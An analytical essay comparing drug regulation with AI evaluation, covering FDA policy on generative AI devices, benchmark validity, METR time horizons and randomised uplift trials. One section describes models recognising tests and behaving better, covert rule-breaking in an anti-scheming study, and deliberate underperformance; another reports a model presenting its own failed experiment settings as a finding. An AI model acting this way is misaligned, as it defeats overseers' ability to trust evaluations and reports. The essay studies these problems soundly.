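The FDA judges a device against its intended use, the purpose the maker offers it for. IDx-DR analyzes four photographs and gives one of two answers, so a reviewer can put every result in a table with four cells. A medical chatbot accepts any question and can answer it in countless ways. It might name the right disease and the wrong dose, or give good advice to one patient and bad advice to another who worded the question differently. Someone has to decide which of these count as errors, and how serious each is, before anyone can calculate an error rate.

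Trials may also need too many patients. The IDx-DR trial's plan required at least 149 people with the disease. Testing a chatbot intended to recognise 100 diseases with the same precision would require 14,900 patients, and a company might never find enough people with the rare diseases.

Intended use also determines whether the FDA reviews a product at all. In 2024 Dexcom, which makes glucose sensors, added a generative feature that gives wellness recommendations to its over-the-counter products, and said the feature needed no FDA submission. A lawyer told MedTech Dive that most generative tools on the market were "dancing around the FDA-regulated space". In January 2026 the agency relaxed its guidance on software that supports doctors' decisions. STAT's *Medical AI safety research must be ramped up now* (2026), an opinion piece, warned that many generative tools that suggest diagnoses could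 now reach clinics without FDA vetting. A rule based on the maker's claims also works badly for general chatbots, which are outside the agency's remit even though many people use them for mental health support.

### The 2026 discussion paper

On 18 August 2026 the FDA asked for comments on a possible approach to regulating medical devices that use generative AI. Its discussion paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, has no legal force and leaves open whether the agency would need new powers from Congress.

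The paper proposes rating each function of a device by how independently the device acts, from giving information to taking action by itself, and by how serious the consequences would be if someone relied on a wrong output. As an example of the first scale, the law firm Arnold & Porter (2026) says that a program that reports a patient's risk of future heart trouble is less directive than one that tells the patient to seek emergency care. Devices that act more independently and could cause more serious harm through errors would generally need more evidence.

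For testing before sale, the FDA suggests a "competency assessment" loosely based on how doctors train and qualify. A company would run benchmarks, then confirm the device's performance in a clinical setting. RAPS, a society for regulatory professionals, reports that the paper cites two studies which judged generative AI "too broad, adaptive, and opaque" for the current device rules. The comparison with doctors has a weakness, because a model that scores well on benchmarks hasn't spent years treating patients under supervision. A doctor who passes an examination has, so the examination doesn't have to prove competence by itself.

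Many generative devices would run on a foundation model, a general-purpose model built by another company. Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), a law firm's analysis, explains that the manufacturer would have to evaluate the finished device. The model's developer could choose to file confidential information about the model with the FDA, but nobody would license the model itself. The manufacturer would also need a way to detect and respond to model updates, which may change the product after testing, whereas IDx could lock its software.

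Covington points out that the paper does not specify how much evidence each part of the grid would require. The paper does raise the possibility of accepting more uncertainty before sale in return for close monitoring afterwards. Detailed rules may be years away. The FDA published its first discussion paper on AI devices in 2019 and was accepting companies' plans for future software changes in 2020, years before Congress authorised the practice and the agency issued guidance on it. The agency had defined a well-controlled drug study in much the same way, by deciding cases before it wrote the rules.

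The FDA received more than 500 comments, according to RAPS's *Stakeholders offer competing views on FDA's regulatory approach*. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026), the largest business federation, supports the two axes but wants objective criteria for placing a device on them, because otherwise two companies could describe similar products differently. It also objects to the word "competency" and prefers tests of specific tasks, such as recognising when a patient needs urgent care. This is a good point, since a list of tasks would restore some of the definite endpoints that made IDx-DR easy to judge. But the list would have to cover what patients ask, and a company has a reason to keep it short.

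The American Medical Association has called for risk-based oversight that protects patients and supports innovation. Kellie Owens, a medical ethicist at New York University, told MedTech Dive that she welcomed the attention to monitoring because she thinks current standards are too loose. She also considers commercial chatbots one of the more dangerous uses of generative AI in health, and the discussion paper would not bring them under review. Generation Patient, a group for young adults with chronic illnesses, wants more oversight of chatbots whether or not companies market them for health.

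### A pilot that lets patients use devices first

The FDA is already testing a way to trade some evidence before sale for monitoring afterwards. Under its *TEMPO for Digital Health Devices Pilot*, the agency can agree not to enforce some of its rules, including the requirement for authorisation before sale, but only for devices used in a Medicare payment programme for chronic conditions. The FDA expects to choose up to about ten American manufacturers in each of four areas. Two areas cover heart, kidney and metabolic conditions, one covers chronic muscle and joint pain, and one covers depression or anxiety. The pilot excludes devices that could pose a serious risk to patients. Manufacturers collect data on how their devices perform, and the FDA expects them to apply for authorisation eventually.

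Dexcom became the first participant in the FDA's TEMPO pilot in July 2026, with a program for people who have diabetes or are at risk of it. Becker's Behavioral Health's *4 companies sign on to FDA’s digital device pilot* reports that three more companies had joined by 21 August. One of them, Limbic, uses an AI voice agent to deliver cognitive behavioural therapy, a structured talking treatment, to Medicare patients with depression or anxiety. Fierce Healthcare's *Limbic selected to FDA pilot, will test voice AI therapy* describes 20-minute telephone sessions overseen by a clinician. The FDA's *Participant Selected for TEMPO for Digital Health Devices Pilot* (2026) states that the agency has not yet evaluated whether the selected devices work for these uses.

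The pilot goes further than the accelerated approval of drugs, where a company must at least show an effect on a surrogate endpoint first. It is still much stricter than the "investigational use" that let Merrell hand out thalidomide, because the FDA picks the participants and asks for regular reports. The FDA may waive rules including its own on informed consent and ethical review boards. But Hogan Lovells, a law firm that called the pilot a "side door", notes that the Medicare programme requires providers to tell patients that the device is in an FDA pilot and to get their consent.

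*You Better Move Fast* (FDA Law Blog, 2025) calls the pilot overdue but inconsistent with a recent FDA warning. The FDA had said that blood pressure products without its clearance come with no assurance of safety or effectiveness. The pilot covers high blood pressure, so similar products may now reach patients without clearance.

The pilot may also produce weaker evidence than it could. The FDA's list of information that would help an application includes performance goals and a statistical plan, but not a comparison group. Depression and anxiety often ease without treatment, and people tend to seek help when they feel worst. Without a comparison group, the data could show common harms and technical failures, but not whether Limbic's therapy works.

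## 2023 to 2026: whether tests of AI models measure what matters

The FDA could put every answer that IDx-DR gave in its trial into a table with four cells. Nobody can do this for a general-purpose model, so testers sample its behaviour and draw conclusions about the rest. They mostly use benchmarks, red-team exercises and agentic task tests, all of which study the model itself. (Experiments on people who use AI are a separate kind of evidence.)

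### How each test produces a result

*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) breaks a benchmark down into a phenomenon, a task and a metric. In the GSM8K benchmark, the phenomenon is multi-step mathematical reasoning, and the task is to answer grade-school math word problems. The metric is exact match. A script compares each of the model's answers with the stored one, and the score is the percentage that match.

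A script can score answers at little expense, and anyone can repeat the test. But the score leaves out whatever the script can't check, such as whether a pupil could follow the explanation. If the questions were in the model's training data, the score partly measures memory. The choice of questions can also hide a weakness. Bean and colleagues give the example of a competition that bans calculators. Because of the ban, its questions use numbers that make the arithmetic easy, so a good score does not predict how a model will do with larger numbers.

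In a red-team exercise, people or other AI models attack a model and record its failures and the prompts that caused them. One successful attack proves that a failure is possible, but finding none proves much less, because the result depends on how skilled the testers were and how long they tried. If testers get past a model's safeguards in 12 of 400 attempts, the 3% rate applies to their attempts, not to ordinary use. Developers can still use the results to fix the failures that testers found.

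An agentic task test gives the model tools, such as a computer with files and a command line, and a job that takes many steps. The best-known example comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. METR estimates how long a human expert needs for each task, has the model attempt the tasks, and fits a logistic curve that relates the model's chance of success to the human time. One way to write such a curve is

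chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + (t ÷ h)ᵇ)

Here t is how long the task takes a human, b sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer, and h is the "time horizon", the task length at which the model succeeds half the time. If h is one hour and b is 1, the model has a 50% chance of completing a one-hour task, a 20% chance for a four-hour task and an 80% chance for a 15-minute task. A one-hour time horizon therefore does not mean people can rely on the model for an hour's work.

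The time humans take on a task is also an uneven measure of how hard it is for AI models. Fithian (2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 models in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* and found that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks were almost equally hard for the models. Extending the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore a much smaller achievement than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

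Agentic tests are closer to real work than quizzes are, but the process of building the tasks can distort them. Epoch AI, a research group, describes the benchmark APEX-Agents, for which bankers, consultants and lawyers wrote tasks and supplied realistic folders full of irrelevant files. The reviewers then used language models to help make the tasks harder, and Epoch could not tell how much less like ordinary work the tasks became.

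Most agentic tests also favour work that a program can grade. In November 2026 METR added longer and more open-ended tasks. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff judged none of the designs useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. They were much better at coding, so anyone who saw only those results would have overestimated the models' judgement.

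### A review of 445 benchmarks

Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the quality it is said to measure. Bean and colleagues studied how well benchmark designers deal with it, starting with 46,114 papers published from 2018 to 2024 at six leading conferences on machine learning and language processing. A keyword search reduced these to 2,189, and a language model then screened out clearly unsuitable papers, leaving 522. Twenty-nine expert reviewers chose 445 that introduced a new benchmark or substantially changed an old one, and answered a fixed list of questions about each.

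| What the reviewers looked for | Share of the 445 benchmarks |
|---|---|
| A definition of the quality being measured | 78.2% |
| Some evidence that the benchmark measures it | 53.4% |
| A comparison with human performance | 32.4% |
| A comparison with a more realistic setting | 31.2% |
| An estimate of uncertainty or a statistical test | 16.0% |
| Complete real-world tasks | under 10% |

The reviewers judged that 47.8% of the definitions described something with no agreed meaning, such as "harmlessness". This is especially a problem for licensing, because a company and a regulator who disagree about what harmlessness means may also disagree about whether a model passed.

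The 53.4% figure reflects a loose standard, since a paper could count if it only suggested that its design captured what users want. Far fewer of the benchmarks would likely count as validated methods in a drug regulator's sense.

The review's individual percentages are approximate, because agreement between two reviewers reading the same paper averaged 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The review covers conference papers up to 2024 and leaves out tests that AI companies keep private, as well as benchmarks from the last two years. Its findings resemble what witnesses told Congress about drug trials before 1962. Some researchers knew how to do the work properly, but most published work fell short.

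### Epoch grades models as it grades its staff

Epoch AI combines the results of many benchmarks into one number, the Epoch Capabilities Index. In November, Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 had set a record of 174. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra is roughly tied with it.

Epoch also tests whether models can do its own employees' jobs. In the October round, it gave six models 11 tasks, including designing graphics and drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) explain that each task has a rubric listing what Epoch would expect from an employee. A model's score is the share of those items its work achieves, and at 100%, Epoch could hand the task over to the model.

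Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra led in October, averaging 65%. Hong and colleagues say Epoch would have rejected or revised all of this work if a person had submitted it. In one task, GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models but set their output limit too low, so 22% of the runs could not return an answer. It then reported these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities. This work could have passed a benchmark that checked only whether the experiment ran and produced a report.

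In the November round, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) again found that none of six models met the employee standard. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% and Fable 5.2 scored 17 points more, although the two are almost level on the benchmark index. There was also a mismatch in October, when GPT-6 Astra was ahead of Fable 5.1 on the index but the two did equally well on Epoch's tasks.

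With so few tasks, part of the 17-point gap could be luck. If November's round also had 11 tasks, and the difference between the two models had a standard deviation of 25 points across tasks, the 95% confidence interval for the average difference would run from about 0 to 34 points. The tasks also come from one small research organisation, and another employer might have ranked the models in the opposite order. Epoch drops tasks once a model can do them reliably, as it did with basic charts, so the averages are lower than they would otherwise be.

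Even with these doubts, the result is a reason for caution about using an index as an endpoint, because an index can summarize benchmark results well and still poorly predict which model will do a particular job better.

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) argues that the gap between benchmarks and real work is much larger. He estimated time horizons from index scores and compared them with data on research tasks inside OpenAI and Google. At an 80% success rate, the benchmark-based horizons were 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's. The exact ratios are unreliable because Naam's conversion from index scores to hours adds errors and the companies' staff chose which tasks to give their models, but the direction agrees with Epoch's findings.

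### Sampling error

A benchmark score also depends on which tasks the benchmark happened to include. The Remote Labor Index consists of 240 freelance projects, such as architectural drawings, animations and web apps. According to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, human evaluators compare each AI result with the work of a paid professional. The score is the share of projects in which the AI's work is at least as good. Claude Fable 5 scored 15.8%, or 38 of the 240 projects.

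If the projects were a random sample of freelance work, the standard error of this score would be

√(0.158 × 0.842 ÷ 240) ≈ 0.024

and the 95% confidence interval is the score plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, or roughly 11% to 20%. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 8.3% (20 projects) and GPT-5.5 scored 6.3% (15 projects). Fable 5 is clearly better than both on this kind of work. The difference between the other two is five projects, and chance could easily account for it. The Decoder gives Fable 5's score as 16.1%, a discrepancy that is tiny compared with the sampling error.

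Expanding the benchmark to 960 projects would halve the interval. But a narrower interval doesn't help if the benchmark measures the wrong thing, and however many freelance projects it included, it would not show whether a model gives safe medical advice.

METR's time horizons are much more uncertain for the most capable models. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026), who works at METR, reported a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. METR had few tasks that long, and for many of them it had to guess how long a person would take. If a law had set a limit at 24 hours, this measurement could not have shown whether the model was above or below it.

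The problem gets worse as models improve, because they solve almost all the tasks in the test and the result depends on the few that remain. METR (2026) found that its estimates were becoming more sensitive to the choice of analysis. Correcting one statistical mistake cut recent models' horizons by up to 20% and had less effect on older models. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) wrote in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these capabilities were "getting harder to measure". Drug regulators rarely face this problem. For example, a trial that counts deaths works as well for a new heart drug as it did for the previous one.

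Trends in time horizons hold up better than single measurements. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a pseudonymous reanalysis, allowed for errors in the recorded times humans take on the tasks. The estimated doubling time for horizons changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, but a systematic error in the human times could make an individual model's horizon 2.3 times too high or too low. These results are more reassuring for forecasters than for a licensing agency, which would have to judge one model at a time.

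### Models that recognise a test

Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to recognize that it is being tested. Test prompts often differ from ordinary ones, for instance by describing unusually tidy situations, and a model can detect these differences. This matters if the model then behaves better than it would in ordinary use.

In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Needham, Edkins and colleagues measured how well models can tell tests from real use. They collected 1,000 prompts and transcripts of both kinds from 61 datasets and asked models to classify each one. The score was the chance that a model would rate a random test as more test-like than a random real conversation. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect judgement gives 1. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best model in the study, reached 0.83, and a group of people reached 0.92. Both models and people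 found agentic tests easier to spot than chats.

That study involved asking models a question they might not have raised themselves, and it did not measure whether the answer affected their behaviour. In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025), Schoen, Nitishinskaya and colleagues trained OpenAI's o3 model to avoid covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule, and the rate of these actions in their tests fell from 13% to 0.4%. But the model's written reasoning often mentioned that it might be in a test. Covert actions became rarer when the researchers altered the reasoning to make such remarks more common, and more frequent when they made the remarks less common. Part of the apparent improvement may therefore have come from the model recognising the test.

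By 2026, models' ability to recognise tests was interfering with safety reviews. According to Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4.6, the outside evaluator Apollo Research briefly tested the model and found no serious misbehaviour. But the model remarked so often on being tested that Apollo did not consider the result much evidence either way. Bengio and colleagues write in the 2026 international safety report that it has become more common for models to distinguish tests from real use, and warn that dangerous capabilities could go undetected as a result.

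A small calculation shows how much a pass can lose. Suppose that a regulator thinks there is a 10% chance that a model is unsafe. A safe model always passes the test, and an unsafe one that behaves normally passes 10% of the time. After a pass, the chance that the model is unsafe falls to

(0.1 × 0.1) ÷ (0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 1) ≈ 1%

Now suppose that an unsafe model recognises the test 80% of the time and behaves well whenever it does. It then passes 82% of the time (0.8 + 0.2 × 0.1). A model that passes still has about an 8% chance of being unsafe, so the regulator learns almost nothing from the result.

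When a model recognises a test, a failure loses less of its value as evidence than a pass does, since the model has still misbehaved. Recognition also affects tests of ability less than tests of behaviour. Noticing the test doesn't help a model solve a problem beyond its ability, though the model could deliberately do worse.

Drug researchers have a related problem, because patients who know they are getting the real treatment may report feeling better. Researchers solve this with blinding, which works because a placebo can look exactly like the drug. It is harder to make an AI test look exactly like real use, especially if the test has to simulate a disaster.

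### What a passing result assumes

Suppose a model goes through n test runs without a single failure. With 95% confidence, its true failure rate is then no higher than about

3 ÷ n

A million clean runs would put the rate below about three in a million. If people then used the model a billion times, that would still allow up to 3,000 failures, which may be tolerable for a spelling mistake but not for instructions that help someone make a weapon. Even this bound holds only under several assumptions:

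- The test prompts resemble the ones people will send. Real users include children, people in distress and people who are trying to break the safeguards, and the third group changes its methods when they stop working.
- The grader notices every failure that matters. Exact matching works for arithmetic, but someone who grades medical advice has to know medicine.
- The model behaves the same way in the test as in use, which evaluation awareness puts in doubt.
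- Nobody changes the model afterwards, as developers and customers often do.
- Failures are independent of one another. Copies of a model share the same flaws, so once somebody finds a prompt that defeats the safeguards, thousands of people can use it on the same day.

Drug trials depend on similar assumptions, but these hold better for drugs. Patients in a trial may be younger or healthier than those who later take the drug, but their bodies work in much the same way, and the factory keeps making the same molecule. One patient's bad reaction also does not make other patients more likely to have it.

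### Whether the science can mature

Weidinger, Raji and their co-authors, who propose an evaluation science for generative AI, think other industries have faced these problems. They draw three lessons from cars, aircraft and medicines: tests should track performance in the real world, researchers should keep refining the tests, and someone has to fund institutions to do the work.

Car safety is their best example of refinement. The industry first blamed drivers and responded with driving lessons and licences. As deaths kept rising, attention moved to the "crashworthiness" of the car, and European regulators then widened that idea to cover pedestrians and cyclists. People could start testing cars before they agreed on a final definition of a safe one.

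AI evaluators can split a vague target into parts they can measure. For misinformation, they can check a model's output for factual accuracy, run a study to see whether people believe the false statements, and examine how those statements spread through the wider system. Developers can also use reports from real use to improve the tests. If users often misunderstand a model's working code, the next benchmark should check whether the code is readable as well as whether it runs.

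Little of this was happening when they wrote. A survey they cite found that fewer than 6% of evaluations of generative AI up to December 2023 took account of how people interact with it. Money is one reason. Running HELM, a broad collection of benchmarks, once on 30 models in 2022 cost $38,000 in fees for the commercial models alone, while researchers could run older benchmarks on a laptop. But a drug trial costs far more than that, so priorities seem to be a bigger obstacle than money.

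In *Beyond Benchmarks*, Stanovsky, Keydar and colleagues (2025) argue that a test can support a safety guarantee only if a causal theory connects the result to untested cases. For example, because force equals mass times acceleration, a car that protects its passengers in a crash at 50 km/h should also protect them at lower speeds. Their drug example is dosing by weight. Biology suggests that weight affects how the body handles a drug, so researchers include patients of various weights and expect the results to hold for similar patients later.

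Deep learning has no such theory, they say, because a model learns billions of numerical weights from data and nobody knows which features of a prompt determine its answer. They imagine a talking toy that must refuse dangerous requests from children. In the toy's benchmark, every dangerous request happens to contain the word "help" and no safe request does. A model could get a perfect score by refusing whenever it sees "help", but it would then answer a request for bomb instructions that leaves the word out. They conclude that a benchmark of any size may fail to predict how a model will behave, since nobody can see which rule it learned.

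They also doubt that mathematical proof can fill the gap. Even checking that a large model starts sentences with a capital letter for every possible input belongs to a class of problems with no known efficient general method. They recommend that a person approve every high-risk decision, and that makers of low-risk products tell users how the products can fail.

The comparison with drugs is the weak part of this argument. The 1948 trial showed that streptomycin saved lives before anyone knew how it disrupts protein production in bacteria. The FDA approved lithium for mania in 1970, and scientists still disagree about how it works. In 1998 the agency approved thalidomide for a painful complication of leprosy, with strict precautions against pregnancy. Researchers didn't identify the protein through which the drug harms the fetus until 2010.

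Theory has also misled regulators. It seemed plausible that flecainide and encainide would prevent sudden death by suppressing extra heartbeats, but the randomised trial showed that the drugs killed people. The trial could show this without explaining how, because random assignment makes the groups alike on average in every respect, including ones that nobody has thought of.

Stanovsky and colleagues partly anticipate this. They concede that approved drugs can have unexplained side effects, and say that regulation needs only the best causal theory available at the time. That is a much weaker requirement, since the theory behind lithium in 1970 was little more than the expectation that future patients would resemble those in the trials.

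Their argument is somewhat stronger when it comes to that expectation. Random assignment shows that a drug worked in the patients who took part. Applying the result to other patients also requires an assumption about what stays the same, and centuries of medicine give good reasons to make that assumption about human bodies. The reasons are much weaker for general-purpose models because, as the toy example shows, two prompts that mean the same thing to a person may produce different behaviour in a model.

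The difficulty varies with the product. IDx-DR also uses deep learning, but the FDA could license it because the inputs were photographs of retinas, the software stayed fixed, and the trial took place in the kind of clinic that would use it. Its sensitivity fell from 97% in the laboratory to 87% in those clinics, which supports Stanovsky and colleagues' warning about unfamiliar inputs. Because testing in realistic conditions revealed the drop, the result also supports Weidinger and colleagues' remedy. On this evidence, the case against benchmarks as proof of safety is strong for open-ended chatbots and rare disasters, but weak for narrow uses in which a tester can sample the inputs the system will receive.

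### What has improved

The statistical standard for evaluating AI models is clearer than it was in 2023. In *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024), Evan Miller of Anthropic explained how to calculate standard errors for benchmark scores. He recommended comparing two models question by question, which usually gives a more precise result than comparing their total scores. He also showed how to adjust for groups of related questions, such as several about the same passage, because ten related questions provide less information than ten separate ones.

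Researchers have also begun to test the benchmarks themselves. In a checklist for designers, Bean and colleagues recommend defining what a benchmark measures, checking for contamination from training data and reporting uncertainty. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) applies two checks from psychology to 56 benchmarks: whether scores agree with those on other tests of the same thing (convergent validity), and whether they differ from scores on tests of something else (discriminant validity). Epoch AI now reviews benchmarks too. In a batch of eight that Mantell and Stewart reported in October, Epoch verified one, found three flawed, and had too little information to judge the other four.

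STREAM, a reporting standard that McCaslin and colleagues published in 2025, lists what a developer should disclose about its tests for chemical and biological risks, so that outsiders can judge whether the results support the developer's conclusions.

The American government has also started to give guidance. In January 2026 the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal standards agency, published a draft of *Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations of Language Models*, which covers how to choose a benchmark for a stated purpose, run it, and analyse and report the results. NIST then published a paper on statistical models that distinguishes an AI model's accuracy on a fixed set of questions from its expected accuracy on the wider range of questions they represent. Developers are free to ignore this guidance, which is advisory, like the outline of good trial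 design that FDA scientists published in the years after the 1938 Act.

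## 2025 and 2026: endpoints and controlled trials for AI

A benchmark measures what a model produces, but the case for a licence depends on what happens once people have the model. The streptomycin trial addressed a similar problem by counting deaths among patients instead of measuring how well the drug killed bacteria in a dish. The nearest equivalent for AI is the uplift study, an experiment that measures how much access to a model improves people's performance at a task.

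Researchers recruit a group of people, let chance decide who gets the AI model, set everyone the same task and compare the results:

uplift = success rate with AI − success rate without AI

If 30 of 100 people succeed with the model and 20 of 100 succeed without it, the uplift is 10 percentage points. Researchers often report the ratio of the two rates instead, which is 1.5 here. Both figures measure how the person and the model perform together, so they also reflect users who ask the wrong question or ignore a good answer.

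Random assignment and a fixed endpoint carry over from drug trials without much trouble. Blinding carries over only in part, because people know whether they are using a chatbot, though the graders needn't know who used one, as in the streptomycin trial.

### Novices in a biology laboratory

Companies and governments worry that AI could help people with little training make biological weapons. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues tested part of this worry in a real laboratory in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026). They recruited 153 people with minimal laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, and gave them five tasks that together model producing a virus from a known genetic sequence. The participants had 39 four-hour sessions between June and August 2025, and received safety training but no scientific guidance.

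One group could use the internet but was blocked from using AI models. The other group could use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the safety classifiers that normally screen for dangerous requests. The researchers registered completion of the three core tasks as the primary endpoint in advance. Assessors judged success without knowing which group a participant was in.

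| | AI and internet | Internet alone |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 77 | 76 |
| Completed all three core tasks (primary endpoint) | 4 (5.2%) | 5 (6.6%) |
| Completed the cell culture task | 53 (68.8%) | 42 (55.3%) |

The ratio for the primary endpoint was 0.79 (95% confidence interval 0.24 to 2.62), so the data are compatible with anything from AI cutting the success rate by three quarters to more than doubling it.

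Other results leaned towards a modest benefit. The AI group was ahead at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. A statistical model that pooled all the tasks estimated a ratio of 1.42 for a typical task, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The researchers chose this analysis after the trial, when they saw how few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than the registered endpoint.

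Over the eight weeks, participants without AI became more convinced that it would have helped them, while those with AI became less convinced that it had. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource.

This trial would not give a regulator enough evidence to pass the models of mid-2025, because it did not rule out a doubling of novices' success rate. Suppose the regulator allowed a model to raise that rate by at most half, a ratio of 1.5. If the model made no difference and 6.6% of people succeeded with or without it, a trial would need about 1,350 people in each group to have an 80% chance of showing that the ratio was below 1.5.

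The number of participants needed falls to about 77 in each group if the endpoint is the cell culture task, at which more than half of the control group succeeded. Surrogate endpoints like this one are attractive because they allow smaller trials. But growing cells is an ordinary skill, and nobody has shown how closely success at it tracks the ability to finish the whole sequence, let alone to carry out an attack.

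Researchers can cut the cost of the test further by leaving out the laboratory. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) describes an experiment with two groups of novices working on computers. Ten people without a science background did written and multiple-choice tasks over two months, and 47 people with science backgrounds and some programming experience did longer coding tasks, typically one each. The tasks came from benchmarks that developers already use on models. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues point out that such benchmarks don't measure manual skill or the knowledge that people gain only by doing the work. Their own trial is a good reason to take this limitation seriously, since models that outscored experts on biology benchmarks did not measurably help novices finish.

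### Experienced programmers

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues at METR, 2025) reports a trial with 16 developers who knew their projects well. The developers listed 246 real tasks, such as fixing bugs, and the researchers randomly allowed or forbade AI tools for each one. When AI was allowed, the developers mostly used the code editor Cursor Pro with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet. The endpoint was the time each task took.

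The developers predicted that AI would cut their time on the tasks by 24%, and afterwards they estimated that it had cut their time by 20%. The tasks actually took 19% longer with AI, with a 95% confidence interval from 2% to 39% longer.

That mistake is a strong argument for controlled trials of AI. Skilled professionals working on their own code got the direction of the effect wrong, even after finishing the work. The doctors who wrote to companies in the 1950s to praise new drugs had no better way of knowing whether the drugs worked.

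Earlier experiments had mostly been favourable to AI. *Echoes of AI* (2025) reviews several of them. In one from 2023, 95 freelance programmers built a small web server, and those with an AI assistant did better. Another found an average speed-up of 21%, but this was no longer statistically significant after the researchers controlled for the developers' skill and familiarity with the task. These results do not necessarily conflict with METR's, because a freelancer starting from nothing has more to gain from a fast first draft than someone who has maintained the same project for years.

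### How fast the results aged

Both trials include the date of their models in the title, which would be unusual in a report on a drug. METR's original finding reversed, or at least disappeared, in about a year. METR collected the original data between February and June 2025 and began a second experiment with newer tools that August. In February 2026 it reported that developers from the first study now appeared to finish tasks 18% faster with AI (95% confidence interval from 38% faster to 9% slower). Newly recruited developers appeared to be 4% faster (15% faster to 9% slower).

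METR did not trust the new figures much either. More developers were refusing to take part because they did not want to work without AI, and some held back the tasks they most wanted its help with. Both probably made AI look less useful than it was. Drug trials have a similar problem when patients refuse to risk getting the placebo.

The biology trial ended in August 2025, and its report appeared in February 2026. In between, Google released Gemini 3 Pro, which scores 154 on the Epoch Capabilities Index. A year after that release, the highest score was 174. According to Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, the highest score had been rising almost twice as fast since April 2024 as in the two years before. The trial's finding about mid-2025 models may still be correct, but it is weak evidence about the models that a regulator would have to judge now.

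A licensing agency could require a company to run the trial on its own model before release, which would solve the problem of testing the wrong model but add months to the launch. Epoch AI was able to test Claude Fable 5.1 in October 2026 and its successor in November, so a model could easily be out of date before an eight-week trial ended. The agency could instead require full trials occasionally and use quicker tests to judge whether a new model differs much from the last one tested. Flu vaccine makers do roughly this when they change the strains each year without a new trial of whether the vaccine prevents flu. They can do so because of decades of experience with almost the same product. For AI, this approach would need a quick test that predicts the results of a full trial, and no such test exists yet.

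### The 2026 guidelines for AI trials

In May 2026, researchers from several universities and institutes published *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation*, a set of 33 common guidelines for such experiments. The guidelines are drawn largely from medicine, psychology, economics and software engineering. They address many of the same issues as the FDA's rules on well-controlled drug studies, with additions for problems that are worse with AI.

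One of these is the unit of randomisation, which is whatever gets randomly assigned to a condition. It was a person in the biology trial and a task in METR's. Randomising tasks lets researchers compare each developer's work with and without AI, which removes differences in skill between developers. But a trick learned from AI on one task may speed up a later task done without it. Where people work together, the guidelines recommend randomising whole teams or classes, since members share what they learn.

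Whole teams provide less information than the same number of separate people, because members of a team resemble one another. Statisticians divide the sample by

1 + (m − 1) × r

where m is the size of each team and r is the correlation between teammates' results. With 20 teams of 10 and a correlation of 0.1, the divisor is 1.9, so 200 people count as about 105.

Contamination occurs when people in the control group use AI anyway. Suppose AI raises success from 20% to 40%, but a quarter of the control group secretly uses it. The control group's success rate rises to 25%, and the measured uplift falls from 20 points to 15. In a trial of a dangerous ability, this error makes a model look safer than it is. The guidelines recommend monitoring which tools participants use. In the biology trial, four of the 76 people in the internet group admitted to occasional use of AI tools, and leaving them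 out did not change the conclusions. Contamination will be harder to prevent as AI becomes part of ordinary search engines and word processors.

The guidelines also recommend using the same version of the model throughout the study. The biology trial let participants switch freely among three companies' models, as a real novice might. However, a licence would have to apply to a single product, and the trial's result can't be attributed to one.

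Anyone making a causal claim should specify the population and task, the kind of AI access, the size of the effect with its confidence interval, the human outcome, the comparison and the period. They should also say that applying the result more widely needs more evidence. For example, METR studied 16 experienced developers working on familiar open-source projects between February and June 2025. Permission to use early-2025 AI tools increased their time per task by an estimated 19% (confidence interval 2% to 39%), compared with working without AI. The headline claim that AI slows programmers down leaves out most of these details.

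For new claims about AI's effects, the guidelines set a threshold of p < 0.005 instead of the usual 0.05. The p-value is the chance of seeing a difference at least this large if there were no real effect. METR's slowdown would not meet this threshold, since its interval only narrowly excludes zero. The stricter threshold also requires larger trials. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the success rate from 6.6% to 13.2%, a trial needs about 540 people in each group instead of about 320.

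This rule sensibly protects against exaggerated claims of benefit, but it seems backwards for assessing danger, because a company that wants to show its model is harmless gains when harm is harder to prove. Drug regulators avoid this by putting the burden of proof on the company, and a licence for AI would have to do the same by requiring the company to establish an upper limit on the effect.

The guidelines are presented as a starting point for a standard, and nobody has yet tested whether following them improves research. The field also has no agreed definition of "uplift." Some researchers use it for any improvement in human performance, the British government's AI institute used it for help to people who intend harm, and OpenAI has occasionally used it for one model's improvement over another.

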